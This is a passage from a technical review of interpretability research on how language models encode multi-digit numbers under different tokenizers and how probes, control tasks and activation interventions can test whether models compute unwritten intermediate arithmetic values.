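The remainder after division by 7 depends on every digit, so a high score would have shown that the last token held the whole number. The low score is inconclusive, because a linear probe for this remainder also failed on Llama 3 8B's embeddings of one-token numbers, which identify all the digits. The model evidently does not encode this remainder linearly, even when all the digits are available.

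### Counting digits from the left

The late arrival of place value caused a practical problem for *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025), which builds a calculator module into Llama 3.1 8B. The module takes the digits of two numbers from the hidden states at layer 1, calculates the answer exactly and feeds it back into the model. Dietz and Klakow trained the module but left the model's weights unchanged.

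The module has a fixed row of slots with one digit in each. It got about 99% of a standard set of arithmetic questions right when Dietz and Klakow put the leading digit in the first slot and filled the row from the left. The more obvious arrangement puts the units digit in the last slot, the tens digit in the one before it, and so on. In many cases, the module with this arrangement failed to learn or did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which got 70% right.

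They explain the difference by where each digit falls among the tokens:

| Number | Tokens | Fourth digit from the left | Fourth digit from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830208 | 830\|208 | First digit of the second token | Third digit of the first token |
| 8302080 | 830\|208\|0 | First digit of the second token | First digit of the second token |
| 83020805 | 830\|208\|05 | First digit of the second token | Second digit of the second token |

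The fourth digit of a number is always in the same place counting from the left, but its place counting from the right depends on the number's length. A module that counted from the right would therefore need the length before it could find the digit. The calculator still needs the place values, but the module can compute them afterwards. Each slot has an eleventh option that means "empty", so the module finds the first empty slot and shifts the digits accordingly.

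This is consistent with Levy and Geva, who counted digits from the right and read them successfully. Their probes read the last token, mostly after the model had gathered the number there, and the numbers had at most four digits. Dietz and Klakow's calculator module read numbers of up to ten digits from a very early layer. It had access to every token in the question, and therefore to information about the number's length, but learning to use that information was apparently hard. Dietz and Klakow give no accuracy figures for the version that counted from the right.

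They expect other tokenizers to suit other arrangements. For example, right-to-left grouping should make counting from the right easier, because the thousands digit is then always the last digit of its token.

### Decimals, separators and scientific notation

The place value of a digit after a decimal point is known as soon as the digit is read. In 0.8302080, the 8 counts tenths whatever follows it. Left-to-right grouping suits these digits because the first chunk, 830, always counts thousandths. Right-to-left grouping would give 8|302|080, and the place value of the first chunk would depend on how many digits followed it.

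Commas give the model only partial information about a digit's place value before it reads the rest of the number. After reading "8," at the start of 8,302,080, it can infer that at least three more digits will follow, but not whether the 8 stands for thousands or millions.

In scientific notation, the size of the number depends mostly on the exponent, which comes last. Yuchi and colleagues trained their magnitude probes on the last token of each numeral. These probes became accurate only after several layers, and for scientific notation the best layers were near the top of the network. The researchers suspect that this is too late to help the model much when it compares two numbers. As evidence, they note that models with better probe results in the first three layers also tended to answer comparison questions more accurately. But this correlation is based on only seven models, and the better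 models may simply be better at both.

There is less evidence about other kinds of numbers. Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, and Yuchi and colleagues used only positive exponents, so neither study covers a value such as 10⁻³ written in scientific notation. Neither study includes negative numbers, which a probe for the logarithm could not represent. Every token in a negative number can attend to the minus sign because it comes before the digits, but these experiments do not test whether information about the sign reaches the last token.

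### The first token, the last token or an average

When the tokenizer splits a word or number, most researchers probe its last token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of word forms, does so because earlier work had found the meaning of whole words there. With numbers, this choice misses the early chunks of very long ones. It also gives poor results in the first few layers, before attention has brought information about the earlier digits to the last token.

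Probing the first token loses much more. In 830|208|0, a probe on that token can recover only the three leading digits, not the other four, at any layer.

Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens includes every digit but can lose their order. Before the first layer, 830|208|0 and 208|830|0 have the same average, so no probe could distinguish 8302080 from 2088300. With single-digit tokens, the same is true of any two numbers with the same digits in a different order. Later layers add information about order, but the average still mixes the last token's hidden state with earlier ones, which cannot contain the whole number. If each digit of 8302080 is a token, the last hidden state makes up only a seventh of the average.

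A researcher can avoid these losses by probing each token separately and joining the results, which should recover every digit of even a very long number. But the probes may do little more than identify the tokens, so their success would not show that the model had combined the tokens into a single number at any one position.

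## How can an intermediate result that is never written down be read?

Suppose a model is asked how many apples are left if someone has 347, gets 231 more and gives away 150. If the model adds first, it gets 578, then subtracts 150 and answers 428. If it does this but writes only the answer, 578 is a latent value. But the model might not compute 578 at all. It could subtract 150 from 231 first, or work out each digit of the answer directly from the three numbers, as in 7 + 1 − 0 = 8 for the units.

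Steps that a model writes out are easier to study, because a researcher knows where each result will appear. In word problems with written steps, most of the probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* recovered the correct result of each step 80% to 90% of the time at the best layers. To find a result that the model doesn't write down, a researcher has to search for the right token, layer and format, and then rule out other reasons a probe might succeed.

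### Partial results in small models

*Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) found early evidence of unwritten intermediate results in transformers trained on mathematics. If the vector at a plus or minus sign contains the result of that operation, then signs with similar results should have similar vectors. The correlation between similarity of results and similarity of vectors was statistically significant but weak, at about 0.31.

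In *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers* (2023), Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on equations such as (154 − 38) − (290 − 67). They joined the hidden states of all the tokens in a layer, found the ten directions along which these varied most, and checked whether the position along any of them correlated with a particular value. In equations of the form a − (b − c), the position along one direction at layer 3 had a correlation of 0.973 with b.

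They then changed the hidden states along this direction while the model solved 617 − (555 − 602) = 664. The model's answer ranged from about 200 to 1,000, roughly as if b had changed. Another direction, at layer 4, also correlated with b (0.81), but changing the hidden states along it did not affect the answer as a change in b would.

However, b appears in the equation, so the model only has to copy it. Matsumoto and colleagues count such numbers as intermediate values, along with computed ones such as b − c. They report high correlations for intermediate values in general up to layer 3, but the intervention they work through is only on b.

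### Running totals in long sums

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, asked pretrained models to add up to 14 numbers without writing any intermediate steps. The larger models got more than half of the sums right when adding up to eight numbers between 1 and 100. Chen and colleagues proposed that models keep a running total, so that in 13 + 24 + 41 =, the hidden state at the second plus sign would contain 37.

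They tested this mainly on Qwen-72B, which has 80 layers and gives each digit its own token. They probed the plus signs and the equals sign, but not the numbers, whose own tokens would have influenced the results. In the easier of two tests, the probe had to choose among ten possible totals. The table shows its best accuracy.

| Token | First ten layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Second plus sign | 92% | 100% |
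| Third plus sign | 92% | 99% |
| Fourth plus sign | 92% | 74% |
| Fifth plus sign | 87% | 62% |
| Equals sign | 75% | 37% |

In the harder test, separate probes read each digit of a three-digit total. They did well at the second plus sign but much worse after it. The units digit became readable at the earliest layer, followed by the tens and then the hundreds. The share of totals with all three digits right equalled the product of the three digits' separate accuracies, which suggests that the model represents the digits independently.

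The results from the first ten layers are hard to interpret. They did not change when the researchers prompted the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple", although accuracy in the later layers fell. Chen and colleagues conclude that the early layers add numbers whatever the task is. But those layers may only have gathered the numbers, and the addition may have happened in the probe. The researchers also tried formulas that ended in a subtraction. This made little difference at the second operator, which is not surprising because the model only had to add up to that point.

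To test whether the model uses its running totals, Chen and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the first number, so that its value could reach them only through the first plus sign. Qwen-72B still solved some sums of one-digit numbers, though clearly fewer than before, so information can pass through a plus sign. But only one number comes before the first plus sign, so the experiment shows that the model can use a copy of that number and doesn't show that it uses a running total.

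They also found that in a + b + c + d, the sum of the last three numbers, b + c + d, became most readable shortly before the full total. A model keeping a running total from the left would have computed a + b + c instead.

### Chains of equations

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, gave Qwen2.5-72B chains such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1 and asked for A directly. Yu then tested whether a linear probe could identify each of the five values at the last token of the prompt. In the later layers, the probe detected the first value, which the prompt states, and the final answer. It could hardly detect the values in between, although the model solved 65% of these five-step problems. Yu suspects that the model guesses the answer from experience.

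By contrast, in a version of Mistral 7B that other researchers had trained to leave out its working, the intermediate values became readable one after another through successive layers. The second value began to rise quickly at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it reached the last values, and it got only 4.8% right. This model was much less accurate than the one without readable steps, but it was also about a tenth of the size.

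Yu looked only at the last token, and the values may have been elsewhere. Reversing the order of the equations cut Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems from 65% to 15%. We would expect this if the model normally works out each value at its own equation, because in reverse order it reads A = B − 1 before it has any information about B. The unfamiliar order alone could also have caused the drop.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, trained linear probes for every token and layer of nine models. The models were given problems with single-digit values in which the answer depended on a sub-answer. Before a model began to write its steps, the probes read the sub-answer correctly 51% of the time and the answer 18% of the time. Once it was writing them, accuracy rose to 95–100%. The researchers conclude that the models compute their results while writing, not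 beforehand. When a model had to answer without steps, the probes read the sub-answer correctly 69% of the time just before the answer.

### Stickers instead of apples

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) studies word problems in which a child receives some stickers and then uses some. They have the same form as the apples problem, a + b − c. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, but it has the most thorough controls of these studies. The model, Ouro-1.4B, runs the same layers up to four times for each token, and its developers hoped the extra rounds would serve as hidden reasoning steps.

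Merin used a probe to try to read the units digit of a + b. The probe could not find the digit before the model began its answer. After the model had received the tens digit of the answer, the probe was about 21 percentage points more accurate than it could have been from copies of the three numbers alone. When the story was changed so that the child lost stickers in the first step, the signal shifted from a + b towards a − b, so it depended on the operation.

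But the signal was very small. After Merin removed the effects of the three numbers and of the answer's digit, a + b explained only 0.6% of the remaining variation in the hidden states. Another possible explanation is that the model computed the answer first and then mixed it with a copy of c in the hidden state. Since answer + c = a + b, a probe cannot distinguish this mixture from a sum that the model computed as an intermediate step.

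### Why small numbers hide the tokenizer

The next table compares the main studies.

| Study | Model | Number tokens | Values | Probe | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto and colleagues | Small transformer | Single digits | Numbers from 1 to 1,000 and their results | Correlation with main directions | All tokens together, each layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Mainly Qwen-72B | Single digits | Sums of one-digit to three-digit numbers | Mostly non-linear, for whole totals or single digits | Operators and equals sign, each layer |
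| Yu | Qwen2.5-72B, trained Mistral 7B | Single digits | 0 to 19 | Linear, 20 classes | Last token of the prompt, each layer (averaged in pairs for Qwen) |
| Kudo and colleagues | Nine models | One token per value | Single digits | Linear | Every token and layer |
| Merin | Ouro-1.4B, Qwen2.5-7B | Single digits | Units digits, single-digit values | Linear | Selected tokens before and within the answer |

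A value from 0 to 9 is one token under every splitting scheme, so Kudo and colleagues' results don't show how a model handles a latent value with several digits. Yu's values run from 0 to 19, so the tokenizer matters there. Qwen2.5 writes 14 as two tokens, 1 and then 4. A probe that could recover only the first token would identify the answers 0 and 2 to 9, but would have to guess among 1 and 10 to 19. It would be right half the time overall.

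Matsumoto et al. and Chen et al. used larger numbers, but their main models give each digit its own token. None of the five studies compares the same multi-digit latent value in models that split numbers differently. Feucht et al. found that Llama 3.1 8B, which has three-digit tokens, computes 14 as an intermediate step in getting from "six months after August" to "February", but that value has only two digits.

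### Choosing the apples problems

A direct comparison needs a model with three-digit tokens and one with single-digit tokens, both able to solve the problems without written steps. Yu found that ordinary models with about 7 billion parameters could hardly solve multi-step problems this way. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B would be a reasonable pair, since they are about the same size, but the first step is to measure how often each answers correctly. A latent value is most likely to be present when the model solves the problem, so it makes sense to report the solved problems separately.

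The original numbers make a poor test. Neither 347 + 231 nor 578 − 150 requires carrying or borrowing, so a model could treat each column separately. Because 150 ends in 0, the latent value 578 and the answer 428 also share the same last digit, so a probe that detects the last digit of the answer would seem to detect the last digit of the latent value.

A better item starts with 347 apples, adds 285, and then gives away 154. The latent value is 632 and the answer is 478. The addition requires two carries and the subtraction requires two borrows. No digit of 632 matches the digit in the same place in any of the other four numbers.

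In a large random set, some digits of the latent value will match the digit in the same place in another number by chance. Removing all such problems would give the probe an unwanted clue, because it could learn to rule out any digit that appears in the same place in another number. It is safer to train on the full set and report accuracy separately for the problems without a match. The third number also has to vary. If it were always 150, the latent value would always be the answer plus 150, and a probe could infer the latent value from the answer.

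The leading digits also need to be balanced. If both addends are random numbers from 100 to 499, about 44% of the sums start with 5 or 6 and only 3% start with 9. A probe that always predicted 5 would be right 22% of the time. Yu avoided this problem by choosing the results first, with equal frequency, and calculating the numbers in the equations from them. In the apples example, a researcher could choose a total from 200 to 999, then a first number below it, and subtract to get the second.

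Finally, the test totals have to be absent from the probe's training set. If 632 is a test total, 347 + 285, 400 + 232 and all other sums that give 632 have to stay out of the training set. Merin also tested probes on wordings that were not in their training data.

### Choosing a format

The probe can look for separate digits, a remainder or the approximate size of the number.

- **Digits**, read with linear or circular probes, are the natural first choice, because both kinds of model appear to hold the numbers they read in this form.
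- **A remainder** is useful for comparing two possible calculations. The sum and difference of two whole numbers are always both odd or both even, so a probe for the last digit of 347 + 231 gets some help from a state that contains only 347 − 231. Merin avoided this by using the remainder after division by 5, which does not depend on whether a number is odd or even.
- **The logarithm of the total** shows only its approximate size. At the accuracy of the best magnitude probes, it could tell 578 from 428 but not from 585.

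Researchers must also state from which end the probe counts digits. The choice makes no difference if all totals have three digits. But 747 + 531 = 1278, and the first digit of that total is the thousands digit, whereas the first digit of a three-digit total is the hundreds digit. Counting from the right keeps the units, tens and hundreds in the same probes for both lengths.

Totals above 999 could also be used to test whether the tokenizer shapes how a model represents numbers it does not write. Llama 3 would write 1278 as 127|8, but a latent value never passes through the tokenizer, so the model need not divide it there. If probes for the chunks 127 and 8 worked much better than probes for thousands, hundreds, tens and units, this would suggest that the tokenizer does have this effect.

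### Where 578 could appear

In "347 apples, 231 more, 150 given away", the words that give the operation come after the numbers, so at the token 231 the model has no information on whether to add or subtract it. The sum can first appear as a definite result at "more", and the answer at "given away". The scan should therefore cover every layer at "more" and at each later token of the prompt. For the single-digit model, it should continue through the first two digits of the answer.

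The table lists predictions, not findings, for the original problem under each tokenizer. The predictions assume that the model reaches 428 by way of 578, and that it computes only what it needs for the next token, as Baeumel and colleagues' hypothesis suggests.

| Token | Three-digit model | Single-digit model |
|---|---|---|
| "more" | No firm prediction: all of 578, if the model adds while it reads | No firm prediction: all of 578, if the model adds while it reads |
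| Last token of the prompt | 5, 7 and 8 | 5, some information about the 7, little about the 8 |
| First token of the answer | The answer is complete | 7, perhaps some information about the 8 |
| Second token of the answer | – | 8 |

To write the 4, the single-digit model needs the hundreds digit of the latent value and must determine whether the tens digit is large enough to subtract 5 without borrowing. In 632 − 154, 6 − 1 is 5, but borrowing reduces the first digit to 4.

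If the predictions are right, a probe for the whole number 578 would fail at each of these last positions in the single-digit model, even though the model used all three digits. Three separate probes at three successive tokens could find the digits. Merin's result fits this pattern, because the units digit of a + b was unreadable before the answer and became readable just before the model had to write the answer's units digit. But the result is equally consistent with the model having already computed the answer's units digit and the probe adding c back.

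There is no firm prediction for "more" because no output at that token depends on the sum. A single-digit model could still add there and retrieve the total later through attention. Finding all of 578 at "more" would therefore not contradict the hypothesis, and would be clear evidence that the model computes the sum before any output depends on it.

### Checking what the probe has learned

The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) treats successful probing as an indirect sign that a model may be working through steps internally. But a probe could also succeed by memorising the totals or by adding the numbers itself, and ruling out each possibility requires a different control.

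Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, test for memorisation. The researcher gives each total a random digit and keeps it the same throughout, so that every problem with the total 578 might have the label 3, and every problem with the total 579 the label 9. A second probe of the same kind learns these labels from the same hidden states. Since they follow no pattern, it can succeed only by memorising the label of each total. The difference between the two probes is called selectivity:

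selectivity = accuracy on real digits − accuracy on random labels.

If a probe gets 90% of the real digits and 85% of the random labels right, its accuracy is little evidence that the model represents the digits. The control has to use totals that occur in both training and test problems, because a probe cannot learn to predict a random label for a new total. The control therefore complements the test on new totals but cannot replace it.

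A control task does not detect when the probe, rather than the model, does the addition. Suppose the hidden state contains the units digits of the two addends as quantities, but the model has not added them. A linear probe can add them itself, which puts each problem at one of 19 points on a line, from 0 to 18. The probe can assign only one stretch of the line to each of the ten possible units digits of the sum. If it labels the points from 5 to 14 correctly, as 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is right for 75 of the 100 possible pairs of digits.

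The hundreds digit is even easier. All totals from 500 to 599 lie next to one another, so a linear probe given precise copies of both addends could identify the hundreds digit every time and estimate the total very well. Success at either task is therefore the weakest evidence that the model has done the addition.

Merin measures this effect with what the preprint calls a copy ceiling. A probe of the same kind receives only the digits in the prompt, each encoded as ten entries with a 1 in the entry for that digit and 0 in the others. If this probe reaches 75% and the probe on the hidden states reaches 78%, only the 3 percentage point difference could reflect computation by the model. The input should also include the third number, and the answer's digits once the model has started to write them.

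A score above the ceiling shows that the model has combined the numbers, but not that it has added them. A neural network mixes its inputs in many ways, and a mixture may make the sum, the difference and other combinations readable at once. Researchers can test for addition by changing the operation. With "347 apples, 231 eaten, 50 given away", the first step gives 116 instead of 578. If the model computes the first step, 578 should be easier to read in the original problem and 116 in the changed one.

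Probe accuracy can be too crude for this comparison. One token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the result of a single-digit calculation, Merin's probes read the sum and the difference almost perfectly, but they did just as well on random functions of the two digits. Merin therefore compared how much of the variation in the hidden states each result explained. Three-digit numbers form far more possible pairs, so testing on new totals should reduce the problem.

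### When the probe finds nothing

Merin also shows that a probe can miss a number that is present. Each question from a school mathematics dataset appeared in ten versions that differed only in one digit of one number, so any difference between their hidden states must come from that digit. Merin subtracted the average hidden state of the ten versions from each one and trained a probe on what remained. At the last token of the prompt, this probe identified the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, and 92% to 97% of the time in the fourth.

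An ordinary probe, which uses one question at a time, got 12% to 27% right, where chance is 10%. Even with 45,000 training questions, its best result was 52%. The digit is present in the hidden state, but its effect there is small compared with the differences between questions. If a probe cannot read a digit that the model only has to copy, its failure to read a latent value is weak evidence that the value is absent.

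The problem largely disappears when the wording is fixed. In bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe read the digits of both numbers 96% to 100% of the time. The problem is therefore unlikely to explain Yu's missing values, because those equations also had a fixed format. A study of the apples problem should start with one wording and add others later. When the wording varies, it can use sets of problems that differ only in the digits of 347 and 231. Both numbers have to change, because if only one does, the total depends on that number alone, and a probe could identify the total from a copy of that number.

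So a probe may fail to read 578 as a whole at the last token of a single-digit model's prompt even if the model did not skip that step. The model may need only the 5 there, or it may hold 578 at "more" or in a form that the probe cannot detect. A skipped step is more likely if separate digit probes also fail at every candidate token but can read the addends. Even then, only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on anything at those tokens.

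### Testing whether the model uses 578

An intermediate value can be readable at a token where the model does not use it. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. The country is a latent value because the model writes only the capital. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier could identify the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the entire hidden state there with one from another question had no effect on the answer at layers up to 20. At the city's token, replacing only the part of the hidden state that represented the country with that of another country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of cases.

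For the apple example, a researcher can copy hidden states from one problem into another, with numbers chosen so that each possible explanation predicts a different answer. The model solves 347 + 231 − 150 = 428, and the copied states come from 362 + 236 − 173 = 425, where the intermediate total is 598.

| What the model takes from the second problem | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 347 + 231 − 150 | 428 |
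| The first number | 362 + 231 − 150 | 443 |
| The second number | 347 + 236 − 150 | 433 |
| The third number | 347 + 231 − 173 | 405 |
| The total, or both addends | 598 − 150 | 448 |
| The finished answer | – | 425 |

An answer of 448 would show that the model had picked up either the total 598 or copies of both addends, 362 and 236. To tell which, the researcher replaces only the part of the hidden state that varies with the total, after removing the directions that represent the addends' digits. Replacing a random part of the same size provides a baseline, and replacing the whole state shows whether the token affects the answer at all.

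Removing the copies can change the result greatly. Merin repeated Kudo and colleagues' task with Qwen2.5-7B, using a shorter form of written steps, and replaced the part of the hidden state that represented the sub-answer with the corresponding part from another problem. The model wrote the other problem's sub-answer in 30% of cases when the copied digit was included and in 2% when it was removed.

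But this correction can also remove the value. In one version without written steps, the correction left only 35% to 54% of the sub-answer's part of the hidden state. Merin's tests on small models suggest that the method cannot reliably detect a value when so little remains. A negative result is therefore informative only if the same method finds a value of similar strength, at a similar distance from the answer, that the model is known to use.

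Merin avoided this difficulty in another test by replacing whole hidden states. When the model answered single-digit problems directly, Merin replaced the states at all five tokens between the sub-answer's equation and the token just before the answer, at every layer. If those tokens carried the sub-answer forward, the model should have produced a particular new answer. It produced that answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the original digit's token. The model apparently did not pass on a separate sub-answer. It still depended on the original digits until about layer 23 of 28 and seems to have combined them late.

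In a variant where a finished answer could also have passed through these tokens, the rate was 8%, so the model may have carried something forward weakly. At the last token of the same prompts, the ordinary probe read the sub-answer correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. The interventions suggest that what the probe read had little to do with how the model reached its answer. In the sticker problems, replacing the part that represented a + b changed the answer's digit in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random part, so it is unclear whether Ouro uses the sum.

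Interventions on single digits should also have different effects under the two tokenizers. If a researcher changes the latent 578 to 573 at the last token of the prompt, the three-digit model should answer 423 instead of 428. In the single-digit model, the same change should have little effect at that token, because the model is about to write the 4. If the change is made after the model has written 42, the last digit should change from 8 to 3. Changing 578 to 678 in the single-digit model should turn the first digit of the answer into a 5 at the last token of the prompt, but have no effect once the model has written the 4.
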